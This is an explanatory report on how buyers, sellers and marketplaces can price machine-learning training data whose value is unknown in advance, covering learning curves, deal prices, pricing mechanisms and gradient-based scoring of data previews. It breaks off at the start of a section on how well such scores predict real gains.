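# How to set prices for training data when its value is unknown in advance

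## Why the value of training data is unknown before it is used

Training data is what a machine-learning model learns from, which can be text, images, recordings, labelled examples, or tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers collect some of it themselves and buy the rest from publishers, online platforms, specialist suppliers and individuals. Buyers and sellers normally agree a price before the buyer trains a model on the data, but how much the data improves the model can be measured only by training and testing it. Research on pricing training data is largely about how buyers, sellers and marketplaces can work out that value.

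Suppose a company's model sorts customer emails and gets 80% of them right on a test that the company chose. This score is the model's utility. A supplier offers 5,000 labelled emails. If adding them raises the score to 84%, their marginal value to this company is four percentage points, or the money those points bring in (the next section covers that conversion). If each point is worth $10,000, the company should pay at most $40,000. But while it is negotiating, the company does not know how large the gain will be, and it could be zero.

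### Four causes of the uncertainty

Training data is harder to value before it is used than a commodity such as steel. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists the main reasons: copies cost nothing to make, usefulness is hard to verify in advance, the same data is worth very different amounts to different buyers, and its value depends on what it is combined with.

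Data is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use leaves just as much for the next. Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once. The cost of making another tonne of steel gives buyer and seller a rough guide to its price, but another copy of a dataset costs almost nothing, so the cost of copying gives them no such guide. Sales to other firms also change what the data is worth to the buyer. A set of fraud records may give one bank an edge over its rivals, but once five rivals have bought it, the same records only help the bank keep up. When the bank signs the contract, it may not know how many more copies the seller will sell.

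The second cause is a paradox in the demand for information that Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The buyer cannot know the information's value before having it, but by then "has in effect acquired it without cost". If a seller of 1,000 worked chemistry problems lets a buyer read them all, the buyer already has the product, but if the seller refuses, the buyer has to guess what it is worth. Arrow expected such buyers to rely on the average past value of that kind of information. Suppose two problem sets look alike from outside, but one is worth $100,000 to the buyer and the other $20,000. The buyer offers $60,000 for either. That is $40,000 too much for the weak set, and if the owner of the strong set will not sell below $80,000, only the weak set is left on the market.

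Secure property rights would resolve the paradox, because a buyer could inspect the data without gaining the right to use it, but Arrow thought the law could provide such rights only in part. *SecDVA* (2026) proposes a cryptographic way for the two sides to compute a dataset's value jointly when the seller will not reveal the data and the buyer's test set is also private. Most sellers instead offer a preview, a small sample that the buyer may examine before deciding. A few give access to the full data before payment. The data supplier Surge AI, in its offer *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, lets trusted laboratories train on a full dataset and pay only if the results improve.

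Even full inspection would not reveal a dataset's value, because that value depends on what data the buyer already holds. A learning curve, which plots model performance against the amount of training data, usually rises steeply and then flattens. Suppose a model's error rate falls in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.3, and a start-up with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 20%. Another 10,000 examples would cut its error rate by 3.8 points, to about 16.2%. A large firm on the same curve with a million examples already has an error rate of about 5%, and the same purchase would cut it by 0.015 points, about 1/250 of the start-up's gain. In *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), Zhang and Zhu, who interviewed and advised people in China's data trade from 2022 to 2025, also place early-stage start-ups on the steep part of the curve.

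Two buyers with equally accurate models can gain different amounts from the same dataset. Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, imagine two firms whose safety classifiers, models that decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful, are each right 70% of the time. Firm A's classifier wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones. Firm B's wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. If safe and harmful responses are equally common, a dataset that eliminated only the wrongful flags would raise A's accuracy to 80% and B's to 78%.

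The value of a dataset also depends on how the buyer uses it. In the example by Huang and colleagues, one dataset corrects 55% of wrongful flags and every missed harm, which raises A's accuracy to 95.5%. But A can first retune its own classifier to let everything through. That classifier alone is then right only half the time, but all its errors are missed harms, which the new data corrects, so the combined system reaches 100%. A seller who knew A's exact accuracy would therefore still have to work out how A planned to use the data.

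The last cause is that datasets can overlap or complement each other. Street photographs from two suppliers might each raise a model's score from 70% to 78%, but raise it only to 79% together because they show the same streets. Whichever set the buyer adds second then looks almost worthless. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) states that a dataset can pass every standard quality check and still be 90% redundant with what the buyer owns. In contrast, speech recordings and their matching transcripts each do little for a speech recogniser alone but help a lot together.

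The order in which a buyer acquires data affects its value. In an experiment in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), a buyer chooses in each round among three providers, each offering 50 labelled examples, and can afford only one. Every purchase updates the model that the buyer uses to judge the next round's offers, so early choices affect later ones. For the largest models, any single work in the training corpus often has a marginal value close to zero, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), though nobody could train the model without the corpus. The same applies to individuals selling their own records. The data-pooling company Vana told Axios that its typical payout was a few dollars, according to Quartz (2026).

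### What buyers pay now

People buy and sell training data even though its value is unknown in advance. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) sorts these deals into five types and lists 24 of them with whatever terms are public. (Kazlauskas is Vana's chief executive.) The list ends in 2025 and has little on made-to-order data. The best public figures for such data come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model practises tasks and receives an automatic score.

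| Contract type | What the buyer pays for | Reported price | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | One book, track, image or minute of video | $5,000 per HarperCollins title (Microsoft); $1–4 per minute of unpublished video | Authors' organisation; press report |
| Aggregate licence | Access to an archive or feed for a fixed term | Over $250 million for five years (News Corp and OpenAI); about $60 million a year (Reddit and Google) | Press reports |
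| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking data | No unit price in the list by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas | None |
| Commissioned work | New data made to order | $200–2,000 per task; about $20,000–300,000 per simulated application | Mostly interviews by Barber and Denain |
| Open commons | Nothing: the data is public | Free | Public datasets such as Common Crawl |

The free row limits the prices in the others, since a buyer who can do nearly as well with public data will not pay much for a private substitute. Exclusivity raises the price, and two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also include Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors, about $3,000 a book, but it settled a lawsuit over unauthorised copies and is a poor guide to what a willing buyer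 would pay.

The 2026 figures vary in reliability. Meta agreed in March to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026). News Corp confirmed the deal but gave no terms, as Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp* notes, and the amount comes from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Sellers' accounts give firmer numbers. The academic publisher Wiley reported $49 million of AI revenue for its 2026 financial year, up 23%, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*, but that company total doesn't show the price of any one dataset. On 30 November, Davies (2026) reported another multi-year agreement in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

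An outsider can learn very little about value from all this, in the first place because most prices are secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals and found no amount for 57 of them. Where money did change hands it was often a lump sum, and they found no sign in the major news contracts of payments that rise with use or retraining. So the price stays put even if the data turns out to be useless, or superb. (Later sections take up contracts that pay by use or by result.)

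A price also falls between two unpublished figures, what the buyer expects to earn from the data and the least its owner would accept. If a buyer expects an archive to bring in $10 million and its owner would accept $1 million, any price in between suits both. Someone who sees them settle at $4 million can infer that the buyer expected at least that much and that the owner would have accepted that much or less. The buyer's figure was itself a forecast made before training. Sellers often start from a different figure. Zhang and Zhu, for example, describe a platform that balked at an image-generation start-up's offers because they did not cover the cost of building up its content.

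It is also hard to tell how much of a deal's price is for training. News Corp's licence to Meta covers chatbot answers as well as training, and OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for its own services. Several of the deals that Jia and colleagues collected are tied to lawsuits, so the price may include a premium for ending or avoiding litigation. In news publishing, training is becoming less common in contracts, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

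OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp about $50 million a year, and Meta reportedly pays up to the same amount. The two companies have different models and different data archives, so they are unlikely to get the same marginal value from the same newspapers. It seems more likely that the first deal served as a precedent for the second, though this is a guess because the terms are private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class the OpenAI licence as exclusive, but whatever exclusivity OpenAI bought did not keep Meta out.

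Investors have no better way to value training data in advance. Reddit's shares fell 21% after it reported results in the summer of 2026 without announcing a new data licence, even though its quarterly sales had risen 61%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

### Learning a value by trading

A series of deals can provide information about the data's value that a single price cannot. The methods in the rest of this report all repeat the same steps: quote a price, observe the result, update the estimate, and quote again.

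Suppose a buyer thinks a new supplier is equally likely to be good or useless. Each batch of data from a good supplier adds two points to the model's score, and a batch from a useless one adds nothing. A point is worth $10,000 to the buyer, so the first batch has an expected value of $10,000. The buyer offers $8,000 and the supplier accepts. After training on the batch, the model scores 1.5 points higher. Scores vary between training runs, so this doesn't prove the supplier is good, but suppose such a gain is four times as likely with a good supplier as with a useless one. The chance that the supplier is good then rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected value of a similar batch rises to 0.8 × $20,000, or $16,000, so the buyer can offer more for it. A result four times as likely with a useless supplier would have cut the expected value to $4,000, and the buyer might have declined to buy more.

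A similar second batch from the same source may add less than the first because it may overlap with data the buyer already owns. A better opinion of the supplier therefore does not automatically justify a higher price.

What the loop can teach depends on who is quoting, since the three possible price-setters see different things.

| Price-setter | Does not know beforehand | Observes after a deal |
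|---|---|---|
| Buyer | How much the data will improve the model; what it cost the seller | Whether the seller accepted; the trained model's score |
| Seller | What the buyer already holds, how the buyer will use the data and what a gain is worth | Whether the buyer paid; seldom the model's score |
| Marketplace | Buyers' values, sellers' costs and how the datasets combine | Acceptances on both sides; the score too, if it trains the model itself |

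Pricing is hardest for the seller. Sellers most often use a posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it price announced before the buyer responds. This method is crude, but Huang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions on the mix of buyers, a seller cannot do better than one posted price for the complete dataset. The right price is hard to find, because when a buyer refuses to pay $50,000, the seller learns only that the buyer's estimate of the data's value was lower.

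A seller who does not know what buyers will pay loses money while finding the best price. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the difference between what the seller earns and what the best fixed pricing policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Suppose ten buyers arrive one at a time, six willing to pay up to $50,000 for a licence and four up to $20,000. A seller who knew this would charge everyone $50,000 and earn $300,000. A seller who does not know it might charge the first four buyers $20,000, sell to all of them and earn $80,000. If the seller then charges the other six $50,000 and three buy, that adds $150,000. The total is $230,000, so the regret is $70,000. A seller with a good learning policy still loses money on experiments, but the average regret per buyer shrinks towards zero as more buyers arrive.

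A buyer cannot see a seller's private cost, which is what the seller spends to collect and share the data, but can sometimes get the seller to reveal it through a truthful mechanism. This is a set of rules under which reporting one's real cost or value is the best strategy. Suppose a buyer wants one of three equally useful datasets, which cost their sellers $3,000, $5,000 and $8,000. If the lowest ask wins and the buyer pays that amount, the seller with the lowest cost should ask for just under $5,000. If the buyer instead pays the second-lowest ask, that seller receives $5,000 by asking for its real cost of $3,000. It would gain nothing by asking for $4,000 and would lose the sale by asking for $6,000. Cong and colleagues give the economist Roger Myerson's general rule that lowering an ask must never turn a winner into a loser, and that each winner must receive the highest amount it could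 have asked for and still won.

The example works because the three datasets are equally useful, which a buyer of training data cannot assume. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers report a price and a quality, and the buyer checks the reported quality once the data arrives.

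## Turning a gain in model performance into money

A buyer first chooses the test that the data should improve. It then sets the baseline, the score its model would reach without the data, and decides how much money each extra point is worth. The most it should pay is the value of the gain minus the costs of using the data.

### The test and the baseline

A buyer is safest choosing the test before looking at any offers, because a buyer that chooses it afterwards can easily pick one that favors the data on offer. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, from the credit bureau Equifax, has a procedure for this. Analysts keep the model and its existing input variables the same while they compare offers. They train the model with and without each offered dataset, and count a gain as zero if chance could explain it.

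Their trial used public records of 284,807 card transactions. The five datasets on offer were taken from these records and given invented prices. The baseline model used 15 variables and already ranked a random fraud above a random legitimate payment 99.67% of the time. Only one dataset produced a gain that passed the check, and that gain was 0.29 percentage points. Another contained two variables that help to spot fraud, but adding them to the model's original 15 produced no detectable gain.

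The analysts recommended buying the winning offer at its invented price of $2 million. But their score only ranks offers against each other and doesn't measure what the gain would earn. To justify that price, each hundredth of a point gained would have to bring in about $69,000.

The baseline may also be better than the buyer's current model, because a buyer can often improve its model by training for more passes on data it already owns. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a formula for the best split of a budget between data and computing. In its illustrative example, data becomes a thousand times more expensive relative to computing, roughly the step from web text to expert-made examples. The best number of passes then rises from about 3 to 1,250, and the best amount of distinct data shrinks about 140-fold. So a buyer considering expensive data should compare it with what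 the same money would achieve if spent on computing.

### What a point is worth

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the example of a logistics company that offers $1,000 for each one-percent improvement in its demand forecasts. The company bids for accuracy rather than for a particular dataset. The paper counts only accuracy above random guessing, so 50% accuracy is worth nothing on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common.

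A company can work out what a percentage point of accuracy is worth from what its errors cost. If it classifies 500,000 insurance claims a year and each mistake takes $10 of staff time to correct, one point prevents 5,000 mistakes and saves $50,000 a year. That is the point's full value if the company expects to replace the model after a year. Agarwal and colleagues keep the value of a point constant however accurate the model becomes, as does *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025). This is reasonable when every prevented mistake saves the same amount.

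### The learning curve and diminishing returns

The usual formula for a learning curve is v(n) = a − b·n^(−g), where v is the model's score and n is the number of training records. The ceiling a is the score the model approaches with unlimited data of this kind. The parameter b sets how far below the ceiling the model starts, and g sets how quickly the gap closes.

Suppose a model trained on n records has an accuracy of 0.90 − 2/√n, and each percentage point is worth $50,000. A buyer with 10,000 records has a model that is 88% accurate. Another 30,000 records would bring it to 89%, so they are worth $50,000. A buyer that already has 40,000 records starts at 89%, and the same 30,000 would bring it to about 89.24%, a gain worth about $12,200. The second buyer starts only one point below the 90% ceiling, so no amount of this data could be worth more than $50,000 to it.

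The formula also shows when to stop buying. The next record is worth about $5 to the first buyer and 63 cents to the second. If a supplier charges $1 a record and there are no other costs, the second buyer should buy none. The first should buy about 19,200, the point at which another record is worth only $1. Its profit would then be about $22,300, compared with $20,000 if it bought all 30,000.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains the shape of the curve by how often different situations occur. The first records cover the common cases, and later ones mostly repeat them. If the frequency of the k-th most common case is proportional to 1/k², the chance that the next case is new falls roughly as 1/√n, as in the example above. Novikov's model leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle a new case because it resembles old ones, so it cannot supply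 the value of g for a real model. But it does suggest that rare cases are worth more than routine ones, and Zhang and Zhu heard the same from data buyers in China. They report that another 10,000 routine cases may add little, while the same number from an institution that sees many rare cases can add much more.

### Costs to subtract

*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) sets a firm's maximum payment for data at the expected gain in revenue over the alternative, minus the extra costs the data brings. These costs exclude labels the firm already holds, which are a sunk cost, and any training run it would have carried out anyway.

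Preparing the data can cost more than training on it. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* that outlining objects in driving images takes 15 to 40 seconds per object, so 100,000 images could need 170 to 460 days of labelling time.

Legal risk is harder to price. The Equifax procedure includes it in a trust score that also covers freshness, completeness and errors, and rejects any dataset that scores below 0.70. Each unresolved question about a dataset's origin lowers the score by 0.10, so an otherwise perfect dataset passes with three such questions. Subtracting the expected cost of a claim, which is its probability multiplied by what it would cost, would be better. The table does this for the two buyers above, using invented costs.

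| | Buyer with 10,000 records | Buyer with 40,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the accuracy gain | $50,000 | $12,200 |
| Extra training compute | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cleaning 30,000 records at $0.20 each | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Legal risk: 2% chance of a $250,000 claim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Most the buyer should pay | $35,000 | Nothing (a loss of $2,800) |

The second buyer should turn the data down even as a gift.

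Some analysts compare purchases by return on investment, the ratio of profit to cost, which can lead a buyer to stop buying too early. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), raising the share of data used for training from 60% to 70% improved a text classifier's score from 0.84 to 0.90, while the return fell from 8.43 to 7.27. But profit can rise while the return falls. For example, spending $10,000 to gain $90,000 gives a return of 8 and a profit of $80,000, while spending $12,000 to gain $98,000 lowers the return to about 7.2 but raises the profit to $86,000.

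### The instrumental value of data

All these calculations start from a test score. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and Its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, ICML 2025) starts instead from the buyer's decision. It defines the instrumental value of data as the expected increase in the buyer's payoff when it acts on the beliefs it holds after seeing the data instead of those it held before.

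In one of their examples, a factory that makes *a* units earns *a*·*y* − *a*², where *y* is the price per unit. Suppose the price is equally likely to be $10 or $30. The factory's best choice is to make 10 units, which earns $100 on average. If data revealed the price in advance, the factory would make 5 units at the low price and 15 at the high price, earning $125 on average, so the data is worth $25. Data about some other market would be worth nothing to the factory, even if it were perfectly accurate.

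Ai and colleagues then derive a formula for Bayesian linear regression. In this model, each label is a weighted sum of known inputs plus random noise, and the buyer has a bell-shaped belief about the weights that narrows with every label. They measure the buyer's uncertainty about its prediction by entropy, which for a bell-shaped belief is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. The value of the data is the expected fall in this entropy. The constants cancel, leaving ½ log(variance before ÷ variance after), which statisticians call information gain.

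If one label cuts the variance from 1 to 1/2, it is worth ½ log 2, or about 0.35. A second label cuts the variance to 1/3 and is worth about 0.20. The variance depends on which inputs the seller labels, not on what the labels turn out to be. Within this model, both sides can therefore compute the value before the buyer sees any labels, which avoids Arrow's paradox.

A label's value matches its information gain only if the buyer measures uncertainty by entropy. If the buyer's losses grow with the square of its prediction error, the two labels are worth 0.50 and 0.17, so the second is worth a third as much as the first, compared with 58% under entropy.

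For other kinds of model, the buyer can compare its existing model with one trained on the old and new data together. In principle this takes one new training run, but scores vary between runs and the buyer may need several to detect a small gain. The buyer also needs access to the data. Data Shapley, a way of dividing credit among data sources that a later section explains, can need a very large number of runs because it averages over many hypothetical combinations of data. A buyer considering a single purchase doesn't need those combinations, because it will add the data to what it already holds. Ai and colleagues point out that a second copy of data the buyer already owns has zero instrumental value but a positive Shapley value.

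### How much of that value a seller can charge

Ai and colleagues next work out how much of the value a single seller can capture. In their model, all buyers start with the same knowledge, but each needs to predict a different kind of case and keeps that need private. If the seller can label any case on request, it can ask each buyer what it needs, label exactly that, and charge the full value. Economists call this full surplus extraction because the buyer gains nothing from the deal.

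Suppose three labels cut the variance of a buyer's prediction from 1 to 1/4. The information gain is ½ log 4, or 0.693, so at $10,000 per unit of information the seller charges $6,930. The buyer cannot do better by lying about which case it needs. If it asks for a related case, whose inputs lie at a 45-degree angle to the ones it needs, and the labels are equally noisy, they still cost $6,930 but are worth only about $2,350 to the buyer. Labels for a noisier case would cost less, but they would also be worth less to the buyer and would never be worth more than their price.

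A seller with a fixed archive has less power. If it delivers the whole archive to everyone and charges by stated need, every buyer will claim to need whatever the archive covers worst, since that claim brings the lowest price. Ai and colleagues propose delivering one weighted combination of the records, matched to the buyer's reported need. They prove that the seller then earns at most log(κ) less than if it had known each buyer's need. The condition number κ compares the kind of case the archive covers best with the kind it covers worst.

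If the archive is even, κ = 1 and the seller loses nothing. At κ = 2 the seller could lose up to 0.693, or $6,930, as much as the whole price in the example above. The bound is a worst case, but it guarantees the seller very little when the archive is uneven and the sale is modest.

Several of the pricing model's assumptions would not hold for real buyers. It assumes that the seller knows what every buyer already knows, how noisy the labels are, and what a unit of information is worth. It also assumes that labels cost nothing to produce and that each buyer needs to predict only one kind of case. Real companies use models on thousands of kinds of case, value accuracy differently, and have other suppliers.

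Buyers also keep their own data secret, and this probably matters most. Huang and colleagues study buyers who alone know what errors their models make. In an example with three types of buyer, tailored datasets would earn the seller 0.31 per buyer on average, where 1 is the value of a perfect classifier. But buyers can retune their models to exploit an offer meant for someone else, so the seller can earn at most 0.30, by setting a single price for the full dataset. Charging each buyer all that the data is worth to them is therefore more plausible for labels made to order, when the seller knows what the buyer lacks, than for archive licences. A seller without that knowledge can use its sales to learn a price curve, a schedule of prices by quantity, as a later section explains.

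### When a higher score does not bring in more money

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but their costs can differ widely. If half of all responses are harmful, Firm A's safety classifier from the previous section wrongly flags 10 of every 100 responses and misses 20 harmful ones. If a wrongful flag costs $1 and a miss costs $10, a dataset that removes all the wrongful flags raises accuracy by ten points and saves $10 per 100 responses. One that removes a quarter of the misses raises accuracy by only five points but saves $50. A buyer that paid by accuracy would prefer the first dataset, even though the second saves $40 more.

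A test can also pass work that customers would reject. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI agents real software problems and checks their code automatically. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure may overstate the problem. A buyer that counted every pass as a finished job could value coding data at twice its worth. The error could be larger or smaller, because the extra passes that new data brings may be rejected at a different rate.

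A score can rise without any improvement in the model if the training data contains the test's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination of this kind as a reason to move to another benchmark. A buyer can protect itself by keeping its test private and searching the offered data for overlaps with it.

Booking.com's staff found that better model performance did not always mean better business performance, according to The Morning Paper's *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). A live experiment can measure the link. Wilm and Normann ran one at the online retailer OTTO, described in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025). They used a single model to serve several groups of shoppers, balancing its test scores differently for each group, and found which scores went with more clicks,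 purchases and units sold. A company that runs such an experiment can replace its assumed $50,000 a point with a measured figure.

### Gains that appear only at a larger scale

The learning-curve formula assumes that each extra record improves the model, but by a little less than the last. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1* with standard learning methods on 72 public datasets, and about 14% of the curves clearly broke the pattern. Some models got worse with more data, and some neural networks improved abruptly once the dataset reached a certain size. The violations were concentrated in a few methods. They affected about 28% of the curves for simple neural networks, compared with 2% for gradient-boosted decision trees. The tests used default settings and mostly small tables of data, so these rates may not apply to large language models.

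A small trial can be misleading if a model improves abruptly once it has enough data. Suppose 5,000 records do nothing for a model but 30,000 would raise its score by two points, worth $100,000. A buyer that scaled up the trial result would value the full dataset at zero. A buyer that saw a 30% chance of the two-point gain would value it at $30,000 before costs.

Some jumps come from the way a test is scored. Novikov shows that pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and new data raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 70%, the pass rate rises only from 0.1% to 3%, and the data looks almost worthless. A further rise to 90% takes the pass rate to 35%. A test that gives credit for each step would show steady progress and make the later gain easier to forecast. But if customers pay only for finished tasks,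 the income does arrive late, and the buyer has to count the first dataset as a step towards it.

A buyer's profit can also depend on its model reaching a set score. In an example by Mahmood and colleagues, a start-up loses an expected profit of $1 million unless its object detector scores above 95% within five years, and each image costs about $1. Small errors in estimating the learning curve then become very expensive. In the worked example above, a buyer with 10,000 records that needs 89% accuracy to win a contract must add 30,000 records. If the true accuracy ceiling is 89.5% instead of 90%, it must add 150,000.

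Mahmood and colleagues therefore estimate a range of possible data requirements. (The next section explains how to fit the curve to a pilot sample.) A buyer that can order only once should keep adding images until the chance that the next one will be the one that reaches the target, multiplied by the $1 million, falls to the $1 cost of an image. In their experiments, the full method, which allows several rounds of buying, missed the target roughly half as often as extrapolating a single curve did.

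## Estimating value before buying, from a sample or from comparable sales

A buyer that knows what a point of accuracy is worth still has to forecast how many points a dataset will add, usually from very little information. *Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 marketplaces and suppliers. Six show buyers only a description of the data, six show a few samples, and nine of the 14 hide their prices. A buyer that can see a thousand records can train on them and extrapolate. With a few dozen, it can check whether they would push its model in a useful direction. With only a description, it has to go by the prices of similar products.

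### Extrapolating from a pilot

In a pilot, the buyer trains its model on several amounts of data, fits the learning-curve formula from the previous section to the scores, and uses it to predict the score with the offered data added. If each pilot is four times as large as the last, the fit needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a buyer trains on 625, 2,500 and 10,000 of its own records and scores 82%, 86% and 88%. The first fourfold increase added four points and the second added two, so the next should add one (in the formula, g = 0.5). All later increases together should add one more, which puts the ceiling at 90%. This is the same curve as in the previous section's example, where another 30,000 records add one point, worth $50,000.

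That curve describes the buyer's own data, and the seller's records may be better or worse. To compare them, the buyer can train on 625 of its own records plus a 1,000-record sample from the seller. If the seller's records are equally good, the model should score about 85%, as it would with 1,625 of the buyer's own. If it scores 84%, which corresponds to about 1,125 records on the curve, each of the seller's records is worth half of one of the buyer's. The seller's 30,000 records then count as 15,000, and the forecast gain falls to 0.74 points, or about $37,000. This may still be too high, because the seller's records may overlap with the 9,375 that the buyer left out of the comparison.

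Small errors in the pilot scores cause large errors in the forecast. If the middle score had been 86.3% instead of 86%, the forecast gain would be 0.67 points, worth about $34,000. At 85.7%, it would be 1.43 points, worth about $71,000. The range widens as the forecast extends further beyond the pilot sizes. If the buyer goes from 10,000 records to a million, the true gain on this curve is 1.8 points, and the two forecasts are 1.1 and 3.0. Averaging nine training runs at each size would cut random variation to a third. With a fourth pilot size, the buyer can also fit the curve to the three smallest pilots and check whether it predicts the score of the largest.

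Tests by Yan and colleagues showed that real learning curves do not always follow the formula. Mahmood and colleagues did better by estimating a range and buying in rounds than by extrapolating a single curve. A pilot forecast is therefore a safer guide to the next modest purchase than to a single very large one.

### Scoring a preview by its gradient

Many previews are too small to train on, but a buyer can still calculate the direction in which they would move its model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures the model's errors on a set of examples, and the gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

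The buyer computes two gradients from the same starting model, one on a few examples of the task it wants to improve (the target task) and one averaged over the preview. The alignment score is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) derives the score from a single training step. If the model takes a small step of size η on dataset *i*, its loss on the target task falls by about η times the score.

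For a model with two parameters and a target gradient of (1, 1), a dataset with gradient (1, 0.1) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. A training step on it with a learning rate of 0.01 would cut the target loss by about 0.011. A dataset with gradient (1, −1) scores zero because its benefit through one parameter cancels its harm through the other. A dataset with gradient (−1, 0) scores −1, and training on it would make the model worse at the target task.

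Zeng and colleagues also test two refinements. The first divides by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions count and a dataset doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large. In the second, the buyer trains briefly on the preview instead of taking one step, and records how much each parameter changed. These changes, known as a task vector, capture more of the effect of training than the first step alone.

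### Correcting for overlap

Alignment scores rate each dataset separately, so two copies of a well-aligned dataset both score high. Zeng and colleagues correct for this with kernel mean matching, which reweights the datasets until their combined gradient matches the target's.

Let dataset *i* have gradient gᵢ and weight wᵢ, with the step size absorbed into the weights. Training on the mixture moves the parameters along the combined gradient, Σwᵢgᵢ. To first order, this lowers the target loss by the alignment between the combined gradient and the target gradient. But the slope changes as the model moves, and a step that is too long overshoots. If the loss has the same curvature, 1/λ, in every direction, the predicted gain is the alignment minus 1/(2λ) times the squared length of the combined gradient.

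Two sets of numbers are enough to write this out. βᵢ is the alignment of dataset *i* with the target, and Kᵢⱼ is the alignment of datasets *i* and *j* with each other. After multiplying by λ and reversing the sign, maximising the gain means finding the weights that

minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼKᵢⱼ − λ Σᵢ wᵢβᵢ, subject to Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ k.

The first term penalises putting weight on datasets that resemble one another, and the second rewards putting weight on datasets that resemble the target. The limit k is a proxy for the number of datasets the buyer can take. This is a quadratic program, meaning the objective has squared terms and the limits are linear. It is convex, so standard software can find the best overall answer. Weights may be negative, which marks a dataset as harmful.

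In Zeng and colleagues' example, λ is 1 and the target gradient is (1, 1). Datasets A and B are identical, with gradient (1, 0.1), and C has gradient (0, 1). The alignment scores are 1.1 for A and B and 1.0 for C, so a buyer that chose the two highest-scoring datasets would buy the same data twice. The table gives the predicted gain for each purchase if each dataset bought has a weight of 1.

| Datasets bought | Alignment with target | Overlap and overshoot penalty | Predicted gain |
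|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A and B | 2.20 | 2.020 | 0.180 |
| A and C | 2.10 | 1.105 | 0.995 |
| A, B and C | 3.20 | 2.720 | 0.480 |

Buying B after A cuts the predicted gain because the formula adds B as a second full step in the same direction, which overshoots. If the buyer can choose the weights freely, it can shorten the step. Because A and B are identical, only the sum of their weights, s, matters. If c is C's weight, then at the minimum 1.01s + 0.1c = 1.1 and 0.1s + c = 1, which gives s = 1 and c = 0.9. The combined gradient is then (1, 1), and the predicted gain is 1. With A and B alone, the best possible gain is about 0.6.

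The program doesn't determine how to split the weight between A and B. Zeng and colleagues give the solution (1, 0, 0.9), but (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) fits the target equally well with the same total weight. If the buyer ranks datasets by weight, the even split puts C first, although A is the better single purchase. A buyer should therefore group near-identical offers and keep only the cheapest of each group before scoring.

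The buyer sees only previews, so its weights will differ from those it would get from the full datasets. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, this error is at most proportional to kN/(μ√m). N is the number of datasets on offer, m is the number of examples in each preview, and μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the table of K values, measures how distinct the datasets' gradients are. Previews must be four times as large to halve the bound, or to keep it constant when the number of datasets doubles.

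The guarantee is weakest where datasets overlap most. For two gradients of length 1 with an alignment of 0.5, μ is 0.5. With an alignment of 0.99, μ is 0.01, and the previews would have to be 2,500 times as large to give the same bound. For exact duplicates such as A and B, μ is zero and the bound doesn't apply. Much of this instability is in how weight is divided between near-copies, which matters little to the buyer. A more serious gap is that the proof treats the target gradient as exact, but a buyer usually has few target examples to estimate it from.

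### How well the scores predict real gains

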